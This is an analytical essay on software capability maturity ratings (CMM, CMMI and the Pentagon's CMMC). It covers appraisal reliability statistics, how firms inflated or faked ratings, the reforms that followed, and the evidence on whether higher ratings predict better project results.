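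The point about contracts fairly defends the SEI's intentions, but it does not show that the grades were sound. It also became less convincing once the Defense Department wrote Level 3 into its rules. People given a detailed report and a number will often use the number, regardless of the instructions.

Eighteen years later, Bollinger and McGowan (2009), in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations*, still thought that 85 yes-or-no answers were an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could bar a firm from federal contracts. But they had come to see CMMI as a collection of reasonable practices and the best available account of what important software systems need. They considered its requirements necessary but not sufficient.

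If that is right, a buyer has reason to reject a firm that lacks the practices but still needs to check one that has them. The practices may not even be necessary, since Bach gave examples of successful companies that he thought would have been at Level 1.

### Would another team reach the same rating?

Integrated System Diagnostics assured the courts that a similarly experienced team with similar data would very likely have documented the same issues. It repeated this sentence under all 17 process areas. The claim is about reliability, the extent to which a procedure gives the same result when repeated.

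The natural way to test an appraisal's reliability is to send two teams to the same firm and compare their ratings, which measures what researchers call interrater agreement. This is expensive, and Fusaro, El Emam and Smith, in *The Internal Consistencies of the 1987 SEI Maturity Questionnaire*, knew of no published study that had done it for the SEI's methods. Researchers have more often measured internal consistency, which is the degree to which the parts of a test agree with one another. This requires only one set of answers from each firm.

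For yes-or-no answers, the usual measure is a coefficient called KR-20:

KR-20 = N/(N − 1) × (1 − Σpq/V)

Here N is the number of questions, p is the share of firms that answer "yes" to a question, q is the share that answer "no", Σpq is the sum of p × q over all the questions, and V is the variance of the firms' total scores. If there are two questions and half the firms answer "yes" to each, Σpq is 0.5. When the same firms say "yes" to both, every total is 0 or 2, so V is 1 and the coefficient is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, which means perfect consistency. When the answers to the two questions are unrelated, V falls to 0.5 and the coefficient to 0. Cronbach's alpha extends this measure to answers on scales with more than two points. By convention, a test used for important decisions should score at least 0.9.

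| Study | Sample | Items | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusaro and colleagues | 40 software maintainers | 25 questions | 0.84 |
| Fusaro and colleagues | 39 software maintainers | 56 questions | 0.92 |
| Jung and Goldenson | 676 appraisals | Level 2 process areas | 0.95 |
| Jung and Goldenson | 408 of these | Level 2; Level 3 | 0.94; 0.96 |
| Jung and Goldenson | 156 of these | Level 2; Level 3; Level 4 | 1; 0.98; 0.97 |
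| Jung and Goldenson | 78 of these | Level 2; Level 3; Levels 4 and 5 together | 1; 0.995; 0.97 |

From both samples, Fusaro and colleagues projected a coefficient of about 0.94 for all 85 questions. That figure is high partly because longer tests generally score higher, and they calculated that a 26-question version would reach only 0.84. Their respondents also rated their own departments in surveys, with no examiner to challenge generous answers.

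Jung and Goldenson used the results of real appraisals, which is a clear improvement, but the organisations had chosen to take part and so were not a random sample. They credited the high coefficients to trained assessors who followed a standard procedure. They also found that process areas tended to pass or fail together in groups that matched Levels 2 and 3, as the model implies. The areas at Levels 4 and 5 formed a single group, so the data did not support treating those levels as separate steps, though few organisations had been rated that high.

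The perfect scores in the table are much weaker evidence than they look. Of the 78 organisations in the smallest sample, 77 had reached Level 2 or higher, and so by definition had satisfied all the Level 2 areas in the analysis. The coefficient of 1 therefore reflects the one organisation at Level 1, which failed all five of those areas. The full sample is more informative because it has 93 organisations at Level 1, but the other 583 still have identical results for Level 2. Some of the consistency comes from the definition of the levels and from which firms sought an appraisal.

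Jung and Goldenson mention one direct comparison, a trial of CMMI in which two teams independently appraised the same organisation against all the requirements up to Level 5. The teams differed on 5 of 79 goals, in each case because new material in the model was hard to interpret. This is good agreement, but it comes from only one organisation.

Even a small rate of disagreement matters when one goal can decide the level. Suppose a firm meets all 37 goals that Level 3 of the CMM requires, and a team judges each goal correctly 98% of the time. If the team's errors are independent, the chance that it judges all 37 correctly and gives the firm the rating it deserves is 0.98 to the power of 37, or about 47%. Real errors probably cluster, since a team that misreads one goal may well misread related ones, so the true chance would be higher. Still, agreement on individual goals will overstate agreement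 on the final level.

### Consistent but wrong

None of these coefficients shows that a rating is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. Jung and Goldenson note that random errors reduce reliability but systematic errors do not. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too heavy is still reliable.

Some systematic errors would increase measured internal consistency. If half the firms in a sample spend a month putting their documents in order before the appraisers arrive and the other half do not, the first group will score higher in every process area. Scores will then correlate more strongly across areas, which raises the coefficient. A real difference in how well the two groups manage their work would raise it in the same way.

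Agreement between two teams is stronger evidence, because it shows that the result does not depend on who judged. But if both teams see the same four projects and the same carefully prepared documents, they can agree and both be wrong about the firm. To find out whether a rating means what buyers think it means, somebody has to compare it with outcomes outside the appraisal, such as how late the firm's next projects are and how many defects its customers find.

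## How ratings have been inflated and what was done about it

In 1993 the SEI's records showed one software organisation at Level 5. Route Fifty reported that 86 organisations said they had reached it by August 2002. Some of that growth was surely real improvement, but a high rating had also become worth a lot of money. American and European companies were sending software work to firms abroad that they had never dealt with, and many used the ratings to shortlist suppliers. The chief information officer of Guardian Life Insurance said that Level 5 had once set a supplier apart but was now "a condition of getting into the game".

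That remark comes from *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), an investigation for *CIO*, a magazine for the executives who buy such services. Koch found several ways firms obtained ratings they had not earned. Much of his evidence is testimony from lead appraisers, some of them anonymous, and it can't establish how common the abuses were.

### Choosing what the appraisers see

A firm can mislead its customers without deceiving the appraisers. It invites them to examine one good unit, receives an accurate rating for that unit, and then advertises it as if it covered the whole company. This is the best documented of the abuses because the advertising was public. Jay Douglass, the SEI's director of business development, told Koch that no company would claim a level for its entire organisation, but Koch searched a news database and found four outsourcing firms, Cognizant, Patni, Satyam and Zensar,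 that claimed "enterprise CMM 5" without explaining where the appraisals had taken place, who had run them or how many projects they covered. Every service company he interviewed said its rating applied across the company, though appraisers had looked at only 10% to 30% of its projects.

The firms argued that a sample of projects should give some evidence about the rest, because from Level 3 upwards everyone in an organisation is supposed to follow the same standard process. That is reasonable if the sample is representative and the company stays much the same. But some Indian firms were adding 50 or 60 developers a week, and firms also took on new kinds of work and bought companies that nobody had appraised. Koch's evidence shows that these firms claimed more than their appraisals had established, but not that their other projects were any worse.

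Readers of the published claims often could not tell how much of a company a rating covered. The sample of Level 5 claimants in Route Fifty's report includes Hewlett-Packard's eSolutions Center in India, which is a specific unit, but also "Boeing Co.", which had many software teams, though the newspaper may have shortened some entries. Lloyd Mosemann similarly complained that the rated unit of a defence contractor was often not the one writing the software. In a speech printed in CrossTalk (2002), he added that about two-thirds of the Defense Department's acquisition spending went to programmes with no maturity requirement. Managers of those programmes had no rule prompting them to ask which unit held the rating.

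Within the chosen unit, a firm can also steer appraisers towards its best projects. *Can you trust software capability evaluations?* (O'Connell and Saiedian, 2000) lists unsuitable sample projects among the practices that distort the SEI's evaluations of bidders. Since half of all CMM appraisals covered four projects or fewer, a large firm with mostly poor projects might need only a handful of good ones. The Defense Department eventually accepted that this was a weakness. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007), by defence officials and an analyst, acknowledges that the sampling rules had not ensured adequate coverage of the unit that received the rating. This confirms that firms could select favourable projects, but not how many did so.

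### Preparing the staff and the paperwork

Jesse Martak, who ran a development group at the defence contractor Westinghouse, told Koch that with the 1987 questionnaire "it was easy to cram for the test". He thought the 1991 model was much harder to exploit, because a good lead appraiser would check whether people really did what they said.

Some firms still coached their staff for appraisal interviews. David Constant, a lead appraiser, found that managers at one company had told all the developers what to say. He stopped the interviews and began naming the people he wanted to see just before each session. This is better evidence than most of the stories because Constant is named and describes his own appraisal. He also thought the company was very good and would have got its level without the coaching. If strong firms also coach their staff, then coaching is a sign that the interviews are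 unreliable, but not that the firm is weak.

The line between coaching and ordinary preparation is hard to draw. In *Appraisals and CMMI Gotchas*, a set of conference slides, the process consultant Sakry (2008) advises firms against rehearsing interviews or creating documents to please the appraiser. She says a mock interview may put nervous people at ease but also teaches them to give rote answers in the model's vocabulary. She objects mainly that all this wastes time, since a firm that really follows the practices will already have the evidence. An appraiser worries instead that documents written the month before a visit can look just like documents written during the work.

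O'Connell also accuses contractors of deliberately giving answers that are vague or too detailed. Both tactics use up the evaluators' time, which may run out before they reach the weaknesses. A team with three days on site has to follow up every vague answer to find out what it means, and if it receives thousands of pages, it can read only a few of them.

Excessive detail can also be innocent. *Shawn Presson's Response to Christopher Koch's Article in CIO* (2004) describes Presson meeting a man whose offshore employer held a Level 4 rating. The firm had more than 300 projects, each with "tailoring guidelines" about as thick as the Manhattan telephone directory. These were supposed to explain how a project adapts the firm's standard process, but every project had written its own from scratch. Presson asked how anyone could manage such varied processes statistically, and saw the man realise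 that nobody could. Presson privately doubted that the firm was even at Level 3. He thought its managers weren't dishonest, but had been forced to do something they did not understand and then told they had succeeded.

Koch reports that a lead appraiser typically headed a team of three to seven employees of the company being appraised. They knew where the problems were, but they also knew which maturity level their employer wanted, and one lead appraiser told Koch that they had "conflicting objectives".

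### Paying for a level

Koch's article opens with a lead appraiser whom he calls Jane Smith. About ten years earlier, she and another appraiser had visited a company that wanted a Level 2 rating so that it could bid for defence contracts. She could tell that it was at Level 1. An executive asked, "How much for a Level 2?" Smith left the room, the other appraiser stayed, and the company got its rating. The story strongly suggests that the company bought its rating, but it comes from one anonymous witness who left before any deal was made.

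Frank Koch, a lead appraiser who shares the journalist's surname, described more recent pressure on the record. He said some consulting companies in China had promised clients a certain level and then expected him to award it, and that his firm refused to work with some consultancies there. His account is good evidence that people tried to buy ratings through him, but he could not know how often other appraisers agreed to such requests.

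Will Hayes, quality manager of the SEI's appraisal programme, acknowledged that the SEI had recently revoked an appraiser's licence for improperly awarding a Level 4 rating. He would not discuss other cases, and the SEI did not publicly name the appraisers it had disciplined. Longtime appraisers told Koch that in the early years the SEI had rarely carried out its threats to remove people.

A firm can get a generous rating without bribing anyone, because it chooses the lead appraiser and pays the fee. The whole appraisal cost about $100,000 in 2004. The firm could also use a lead appraiser from its own staff. Appraisers known to be strict may get less work, so the market favours lenient ones even if all of them are sincere. In a slide presentation, Sakry said that some appraisers had been too generous at Levels 4 and 5, and asked whether they had misunderstood the model or sold a level. An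 outsider would find it very hard to tell, particularly because honest teams can disagree over a goal.

### Old ratings and invented ones

Until 2006, ratings did not expire. A firm could earn Level 5, double in size, lose the managers who had earned it, and still advertise the rating. Most of the experts Koch consulted thought a firm had probably changed levels if its appraisal was more than two years old. Presson thought even a six-week-old appraisal could be out of date if the firm was going through a merger or rapid growth.

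Other firms made up their ratings. Ron Radice, who had adapted Crosby's grid to software at IBM and later became a lead appraiser, worked with a Chicago company that in 2003 had believed an offshore supplier's claim to be at Level 4, though nobody had ever appraised the supplier. Radice would not name it. Douglass, who had denied that companies exaggerated the scope of their ratings, said he was sure that some organisations claimed Level 5 without ever submitting anything to the SEI.

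Such lies were easy to tell because buyers had no good way to check. Appraisers had to file their results with the SEI, which kept them confidential and let firms publish what they liked. A customer could ask a supplier for the appraisers' final report, though one appraiser complained that companies often had her reduce the findings to a few shallow slides. Few customers asked for the report. V. Srinivisan, the head of ICICI Infotech, an Indian firm that claimed Level 5, said that not even 10% of his customers wanted proof.

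In *Maintain control*, an editorial in the trade paper *Government Computer News*, Temin compared software ratings to the power ratings of hi-fi equipment in the 1960s. Manufacturers could advertise a 25-watt amplifier as having 150 watts of "peak music power", until buyers learned what the figures meant and the industry settled on more comparable ones. Temin doubted that software ratings could improve in the same way, because software development is harder to measure than amplifier power. He advised agencies to ask when a supplier got its rating, what it did to maintain it, and whether the developers who had earned it still worked there.

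### Presson's reply to Koch

Koch's article criticizes the suppliers and the SEI most, but Presson put most of the blame on the buyers, because suppliers will produce a rating if a customer insists on one without knowing what it means. One of Presson's colleagues had asked a company why it felt ready for a Level 4 appraisal, and its representative answered that the company was profitable. As they talked further, it became clear that he did not understand even Level 2. Presson pointed out that many Level 1 firms make a great deal of money until a few key people leave.

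Presson also thought that a buyer who had read the model could catch many false claims unaided. Koch had written that an assessment means little if the company lacks an excellent staff training programme. Presson replied that this was too mild. The model requires a reasonable training programme at Level 3, so he argued that any assessment placing a firm without one at Level 3 or above is probably "a deliberate sham".

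Presson's remedy was for buyers to sponsor their own appraisals and decide what the appraisals should cover. For example, a bank could insist that the appraisers look only at projects involving financial processes. Buyers should also ask who paid the appraiser and whether the rest of the team came from outside the firm being appraised.

This is good advice for a large customer, and it would deal with most of the tricks described so far. But it would be expensive for a small one, and if every customer did it, a popular supplier would face one appraisal after another, a problem the Defense Department had already run into with its own evaluations. A buyer who knows the model well and can afford a private appraisal also has much less need for a published rating. Presson disagrees with Koch more about who is at fault than about the facts, and his own story of the Level 4 firm with 300 sets of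 guidelines is another example of an undeserved rating.

### When pretence pays

Watts Humphrey told Koch that when a simple number has a lot of money riding on it, "someone's going to cheat". A small model shows when this is likely. Suppose a firm can improve its practices at a cost R, or put on a convincing show for a smaller cost F. Either way it wins the rating and the contracts that come with it, so these benefits cancel out. If it pretends, there is a probability p that somebody finds out, and the firm then loses an amount L in cancelled contracts, penalties and reputation. On average, pretence is cheaper when

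F + p × L < R, which is the same as p < (R − F)/L.

As an illustration, suppose real improvement costs a firm $2 million, pretending to improve costs $0.3 million, and being caught costs a further $10 million. Pretending saves $1.7 million up front, so it is cheaper on average if the chance of detection is below 1.7/10, or 17%. The expected cost of pretending is $1.3 million at a 10% chance of detection and $2.8 million at 25%, compared with $2 million for real improvement.

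The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Pretence pays if the chance of detection is |
|---|---|
| Original figures | Below 17% |
| Improvement also saves the firm $1 million in rework | Below 7% |
| Improvement also saves the firm $2 million in rework | Never worthwhile |
| A firm that is caught loses $50 million | Below 3.4% |
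| A firm that is caught loses $3 million | Below 57% |
| A firm that is caught loses $1 million | Always worthwhile |

The second and third rows reflect what the model's supporters believe. If good practices pay for themselves, a sensible firm has no reason to fake them. But improvement is slow, and Koch put the average time to move from Level 1 to Level 5 at seven years. A firm that needs a rating to bid next spring may fake them even if it would gain from improving in the long run.

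The last row may be closest to the situation in 2004. Hardly any customers checked ratings, the SEI did not expose false claims, and a firm that exaggerated the scope of a genuine rating could always call it a misunderstanding. Under those conditions, more frequent checks would achieve little unless offenders also faced a penalty.

The model assumes that pretence always wins the rating, that firms care only about money, and that they know whether they are improving their processes or only pretending to, though the managers in Presson's story apparently did not know. It also omits the choice lead appraisers face between the fees they can earn by being lenient and the risk of losing their licence.

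### What the SEI changed

By the mid-2000s the Defense Department had its own reasons to doubt the ratings. Schaeffer and colleagues report that suppliers appeared to be working at lower levels than they had achieved in formal appraisals. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees contractors' work for the department, collected data that confirmed the mismatch. This is probably the strongest evidence that ratings overstated what buyers would get, because it came from officials who could watch the work. The article doesn't say how many suppliers fell short, or by how much.

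The mismatch could have arisen even if the appraisals were right. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that some firms were slow to apply their standard processes to new projects, or never did. A firm could therefore earn its rating honestly on established projects and then use weaker processes for a new customer. Rick Harris of OnStar, a General Motors division, had told Koch about a manager at a Level 5 supplier who did not know how to plan software tests, so Harris's staff had to train him. Such a gap in skills could come from a false rating, an outdated one, or an accurate one that did not extend to Harris's project.

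The Defense Department and an industry association, which jointly sponsored CMMI, responded with version 1.2 in 2006. It made several abuses harder.

| New rule | Abuse it addresses |
|---|---|
| Ratings lapse after three years | Citing old ratings |
| A disclosure statement names the units and projects examined and gives the share of projects sampled | Advertising one unit's rating for the whole company |
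| Defence contractors that want a rating considered must post this statement on the SEI's website | Inventing ratings |
| The SEI must accept the results before a firm announces them | Careless or improper appraisals |
| The lead appraiser may not come from the organisation that sponsors the appraisal | Leniency towards an employer |
| Documents used as evidence must be older than the appraisal | Writing paperwork for the visit |

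The last rule, which stops a firm from writing documents during the appraisal, comes from slides by Hayes (2006), *Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals*. The slides also announced the end of permanent ratings ("No More Level for Life!"). A firm that plans ahead can still write the documents a month before the appraisal.

Expiry dates remove stale ratings and also discourage cheating. In the illustrative model, a firm that wants to keep a false rating for nine years must now fake its practices at three appraisals instead of one, at a total cost of $0.9 million, and it risks exposure each time. Faking then pays only if the overall chance of being caught is below 11%, or about 4% per appraisal. This assumes that genuine practices cost nothing to maintain. Upkeep costs would raise the threshold, but repeated appraisals would still make cheating less attractive than a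 single one does.

Publishing the results probably did the most to stop suppliers from inventing ratings, because buyers could then look them up. The CMMI Institute now describes itself as the only body that may affirm a CMMI rating, and it encourages buyers to check the published results. However, the scope statements help only buyers who read them. A buyer who looks only at the number can be misled by an accurate rating for a different unit from the one that will do the work.

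The independence rule applied only to the lead appraiser, whom the firm still chose and paid. The other team members could still be the firm's own staff. A year later, Hayes (2007) stated in *Appraisal Program Quality Report* that nobody should appraise their own work, but listed several questions that the SEI had not settled. These included how much coaching an appraiser could give a client and whether someone could stay objective after a series of informal appraisals of the same firm. Many lead appraisers were also consultants, so strict answers would have cost them business.

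### Extra checks on Levels 4 and 5

The highest ratings received the most attention. Schaeffer and colleagues report that appraisers had differed widely over what Levels 4 and 5 meant. Some organisations put a single minor process under statistical control, which let them claim high maturity for something trivial, while others tried to control everything. Lead appraisers therefore had to state which processes a firm managed statistically, which process areas these belonged to and which business goals they served.

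Many lead appraisers did not comply at first. Hayes's 2007 slides list the common faults: some reports mentioned no processes or no business goals, and others buried the answer in irrelevant material. He attributed some of the faults to appraisers who did not know about the rules or see the point of them. The list suggests that the SEI was now reading the reports, which it had not done in the 1990s. But an appraiser who could not say what a firm controlled statistically may have had little basis for awarding Level 4.

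By 2006 the SEI was auditing at least the paperwork from every appraisal. In January 2008 the lead appraiser Dalton (2008) wrote that the SEI had promised to audit every appraisal at Levels 4 and 5, with special attention to firms that tried to go straight to those levels. Paper audits can catch missing information and odd patterns, but not a well-rehearsed interview. Hayes admitted that visiting a firm after its appraisal was very difficult, and said that the SEI would start sending auditors to appraisals in progress, sometimes at random. An auditor who sits in on interviews is much more likely to notice that every developer gives the same answer.

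The SEI also began to certify lead appraisers separately for high maturity work. By November 2006 it had received 121 applications and reviewed 84, of which 66 passed and 18 failed. Thirteen of the 18 appealed and nine succeeded, so about 89% of the reviewed applicants got through this stage. They then faced an oral examination, which may have been stricter. The CMMI Institute's later *High Maturity Experience Requirements for High Maturity Mini-Teams* also required relevant experience of every team member who judges the high maturity practices. These measures help against appraisers who do not understand statistics, but do much less to stop those who do from inflating ratings for the fee.

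There is little evidence on whether the reforms worked. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the integrity of the model and its appraisals had improved significantly, but this was less than a year after the new rules appeared, and they gave no figures. Hayes reported that lead appraisers thanked the SEI for auditing them. But Sakry's 2008 slides quote a complaint that a supplier claiming Level 5 did not "even act Level 2", though that supplier may have earned its rating under the old rules. If the contract management agency had repeated its survey a few years later and published the numbers, buyers would have had a fair test of the reforms.

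### Projects drawn at random

Earlier versions of CMMI left the choice of which projects to appraise largely to the firm and its lead appraiser. Version 2.0 replaced this with a random sample.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a unit has 40 projects, of which only 10 follow the required practices, and the appraisers look at four. If the firm chooses the four, it can pass every time. If the draw is random, the chance that all four come from the good 10 is

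(10/40) × (9/39) × (8/38) × (7/37) ≈ 0.23%,

or about 1 in 435. Even a unit with 30 good projects out of 40 would have only a 30% chance of drawing four good ones. Real appraisal teams tolerate some weaknesses, so actual firms would do better than this, but random selection clearly removes most of the advantage of having a few showpiece projects.

Selecting projects at random also makes pretence more expensive. In the illustrative model, the firm spent $0.3 million on pretence. If that paid for tidying up four projects, each cost $75,000. A firm that does not know which projects the appraisers will see has to tidy up all 40, which costs $3 million, while real improvement costs only $2 million. This advantage disappears if the firm learns the selection early enough to prepare only those four.

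Random selection doesn't stop a firm from choosing which projects make up the organisational unit. If the firm includes only its 10 good projects, every possible sample will pass, and only a careful reader of the scope statement will notice that the other 30 are missing. The case for random selection also rests only on arithmetic so far. Comparing similar firms' ratings from before and after the change would be more convincing, and the CMMI Institute should have the records needed.

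### The Pentagon's cybersecurity ratings

The Defense Department met many of the same problems when it turned to its contractors' cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2019, borrows its name and its use of levels from the older models. But it mainly checks whether contractors have put specific security controls in place, such as those in Special Publication 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

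Contractors had previously reported their own compliance with that standard, and a case against the defence contractor MORSECorp shows how inaccurate such reports could be. According to the Justice Department, the firm gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale that runs from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the firm that its true score was −142. The firm did not correct the official record until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case.

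The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. People who report a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. A former employee of the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne did so, and the company settled for $9 million in 2022. In the incentive model, the law raises both the loss to a firm that is caught and the chance of catching it, since employees usually know whether the security controls exist. CMMI had nothing comparable. But settlements can't be used to count the false reports that go unnoticed, and a firm that settles has not necessarily been found liable.

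The CMMC added two safeguards. A senior official at each contractor must affirm compliance after an assessment and every year after that, which makes it harder for the company to blame a false statement on a misunderstanding. Many contractors would also need a certificate from an outside assessor, and the rules bar assessors from certifying a firm they helped prepare within the previous three years. This restriction gives a definite answer to the kind of question Hayes left open in 2007, although the contractor still chooses and pays its assessor.

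*CMMC* (Alspach, 2026) explains that the requirement for outside assessment was to start applying widely on 10 November 2026. But in July the department suspended it and set up a task force to review the whole programme. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research had suggested that the requirement would drive many companies out of defence work, and small businesses faced compliance costs estimated at over $7 billion.

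A shortage of assessors had made matters worse. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported in May that there were only around 100, while experts thought the programme needed thousands. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives both the shortage and cost as reasons for the suspension. A scheme short of assessors could lower its standards for them, but it would then risk repeating CMMI's trouble with lenient appraisers.

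During the pause, contractors must still meet the NIST standard. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department relies on their self-assessments and a limited number of assessments by government staff. Contractors still risk liability under the False Claims Act if they falsify a self-assessment. But outside assessors will no longer routinely check self-assessments before the department awards a contract, so detection will depend more on employees who come forward.

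Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told a conference in September that compliance is a check at one point in time and is not the same as security. The programme also focused on protecting data and did not cover the machinery on contractors' production lines. More than half of the respondents to the department's request for comments supported the pause. The assessment firms, which have a commercial interest, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies conceded that the department had not yet worked this out. Katie Arrington, who previously held Davies's post, opposed any retreat and argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

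In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The requirement for outside assessment was still on hold in early November, a week before it had been due to take effect.

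## Whether higher ratings predict better results

A maturity rating has predictive validity if it forecasts the results people use it to forecast. Buyers mostly want to know whether a firm's next projects will meet their budgets and deadlines, and how many defects the software will contain. Researchers have tested predictive validity by comparing ratings with results across many firms or projects, and by following single firms as their ratings rose.

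El Emam and Goldenson's *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (1999) points out that comparing firms' ratings with their results tests both whether the model's practices improve results and whether the rating shows how far a firm follows them. If highly rated firms do no better than the rest, the practices may be useless, or the ratings may be wrong (for instance, because firms have inflated them). The difference matters to a firm deciding what to improve, but a buyer can ignore it because the practices and the rating come together.

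### What firms reported about themselves

In 1993 the SEI surveyed people who worked on process improvement, and they said they most needed figures on its benefits. The SEI then asked 20 early adopters of the CMM to share whatever data they had. Seven dropped out, some because they could not release their data and others because their measurements had little to do with the CMM. *Benefits of CMM-Based Software Process Improvement* (Herbsleb, Carleton and colleagues, 1994) reported results from the other 13, which included Motorola, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments.

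| Measure | Organisations with data | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in productivity | 4 | 9–67% | 35% |
| Yearly gain in defects found before testing | 3 | 6–25% | 22% |
| Yearly cut in development time | 2 | 15–23% | 19% |
| Yearly cut in defect reports after release | 5 | 10–94% | 39% |
| Savings per dollar spent on improvement | 5 | $4.00–8.80 | $5.00 |

Some of these results are impressive. One organisation cut its defect reports by 39% a year for nine years, which compounds to a fall of about 99%. But with so few data points, each median depends on the circumstances of one or two firms. The 67% gain in productivity came mainly from comparing two projects, only one of which had adopted the improved process. The next highest gain, 58%, drops to 28% without reused code. The 94% cut in defect reports was measured over 18 months starting with a major release, after which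 the firm wrote much less new code. Another firm cut its reports by 70% in a year, partly because it started from a high rate. A firm that begins an improvement programme after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year even without the programme.

The savings also look larger than they were, because the costs included training, appraisals and the improvement group's staff but not the time everyone else spent putting new procedures into place.

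Herbsleb and colleagues acknowledged the larger problems. A firm can raise its productivity by letting quality slip, and most of the 13 firms did not supply enough measures to rule this out. Readers can't check by comparing a firm's results across charts, because the SEI protected its sources by giving the same firm different letters in different charts. All 13 had had good experiences with the CMM, and their data came from divisions and projects that had succeeded. Herbsleb and colleagues therefore presented the results as signs of what was possible and said they did not know how typical the results were.

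The following year, *After the Appraisal* (Goldenson and Herbsleb, 1995) reported a survey of a broader group of people whose organisations had been through a CMM appraisal. As El Emam and Goldenson summarise the results, respondents from organisations at higher maturity levels more often rated their organisation good or excellent on meeting schedules, product quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and staff morale, but there was no significant difference in keeping to budgets. The survey does not rely on a handful of success stories, but it collected opinions rather than measured results, and people whose firm has just reached Level 3 may well judge its products more kindly.

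The SEI studied the question again after CMMI replaced the CMM. *Performance Results of CMMI-Based Process Improvement* (Gibson, Goldenson and Kost, 2006) covers 35 organisations and draws mostly on conference talks and papers by their own staff. The median improvement was 34% for cost, 50% for schedule, 61% for productivity, 48% for quality and 14% for customer satisfaction. Among organisations that calculated their return, the median was four dollars for each dollar spent.

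These medians combine very different measures. The cost category includes lower spending, lower overheads and more accurate estimates, over periods of varying length. One firm's 132% improvement in quality can't be a fall in defects, because no count can fall by more than 100%. The size of an improvement also depends on the starting point. Projects at NCR's Scottish business were a little over 60 days off plan on average when it held a Level 3 rating under the old CMM. The average rose noticeably when the business began to move to CMMI, then fell below 20 days. Measured from 60 days, the improvement is about two-thirds. Gibson and colleagues also report it as a fall from about 130 days, which makes it about 85%.

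Only one of the 134 results behind the medians was negative, a slight dip in customer satisfaction that remained excellent. Even a very good programme should produce more failures than that. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that organisations rarely discuss their disappointments publicly, but argue that so many consistent results from such different measures are highly unlikely to have occurred by chance. That is true, but the main worry is selective reporting. If only firms with good results report them, the results will be consistently good however well the model works on average.

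### Following one firm as it improves

A study of one firm over time avoids comparing firms that differ in their staff, customers and products. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) examined 30 products that a major IT firm developed. Products made at higher maturity levels had higher quality. The extra reviews and planning took effort, but better quality saved more effort by reducing rework, so the firm spent less time and effort on each product overall. This supports Humphrey's original argument that it is cheaper to catch mistakes early.

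The size of the effect is harder to establish. *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) cites an estimate from Harter's research, based on 33 products from one company, that a 1% improvement in process maturity went with a 1.589% increase in quality. But maturity levels are grades, and 1% of a grade has no clear meaning. If the levels are treated as ordinary numbers, moving from Level 2 to Level 3 is a 50% improvement, which multiplies quality by 1.5 to the power of 1.589, or about 1.9. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 is a 25% improvement and multiplies quality by only about 1.4. That difference comes from how the levels are numbered, so it is not evidence that the lower step matters more.

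Agrawal and Chari also cite a Motorola unit that went from Level 2 to Level 5 while its defects fell sevenfold, from 890 to about 126 per million lines of code, adjusted for programming language. Motorola was a leading champion of the CMM, so it is hardly typical.

A simple defect count gives a misspelt menu the same weight as a system crash. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) therefore examined the severity of 7,545 defects in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* The defects came from one inventory management system with 7.7 million lines of code, built by a firm that rose from Level 1 to Level 5 over the 20 years the data cover. On the usual scale, a severe defect crashes the system or makes it fail at some function, for example by losing data. As the firm's maturity rose, defects were significantly less likely to be severe. The benefit was greater for large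 or complex projects and smaller when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete.

This is probably the best designed of the favourable studies. The firm, the system and the customer's general purpose stayed the same, and Harter and colleagues adjusted for each project's size, complexity and ambiguity. But other things also change over 20 years, such as programmers' tools and their knowledge of the system, and improvements in either could reduce severe defects without the CMM. Whatever the cause, we can't tell from one firm's history whether another firm with a Level 5 rating will do as well.

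### Air Force contracts

The Air Force had unusually good data for comparing firms, because all its contractors had to report costs and progress in the same format. In 1994, Flowe and Thordahl used these reports to compare contractors' CMM ratings with how well their projects kept to plan. El Emam and Goldenson later reanalysed 25 of the projects, none rated above Level 3.

The study used two indices:

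Cost index = budgeted cost of the work done ÷ actual cost of that work

Schedule index = budgeted cost of the work done ÷ budgeted cost of the work planned by that date

A project that has spent $10 million on work budgeted at $8 million has a cost index of 0.8. An index of 1 means the project is exactly on target. According to the CMM, mature firms will come closer to their targets, so El Emam and Goldenson measured each project's distance from 1 in either direction. They published the data for every project, and the results are below.

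| Level | Projects | Median distance from cost target (range) | Median distance from schedule target (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 76% (15–80%) | 45% (6–87%) |
| 2 | 11 | 22% (11–105%) | 5% (0–10%) |
| 3 | 11 | 5% (1–21%) | 5% (0–22%) |

If ratings and cost accuracy were unrelated, a trend as strong as the one for costs would turn up only about once in 10,000 tries. The trend for schedules is much weaker. It barely passed El Emam and Goldenson's lenient test of significance, and it depends on three projects at Level 1, because Levels 2 and 3 look the same.

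However, buyers don't always want accuracy. The project furthest from its cost target was at Level 2 and had completed $2.05 worth of planned work for every dollar it spent. Few customers would object to an error in that direction. When El Emam and Goldenson tested whether higher-rated projects got more work done per dollar, the result for costs was not significant.

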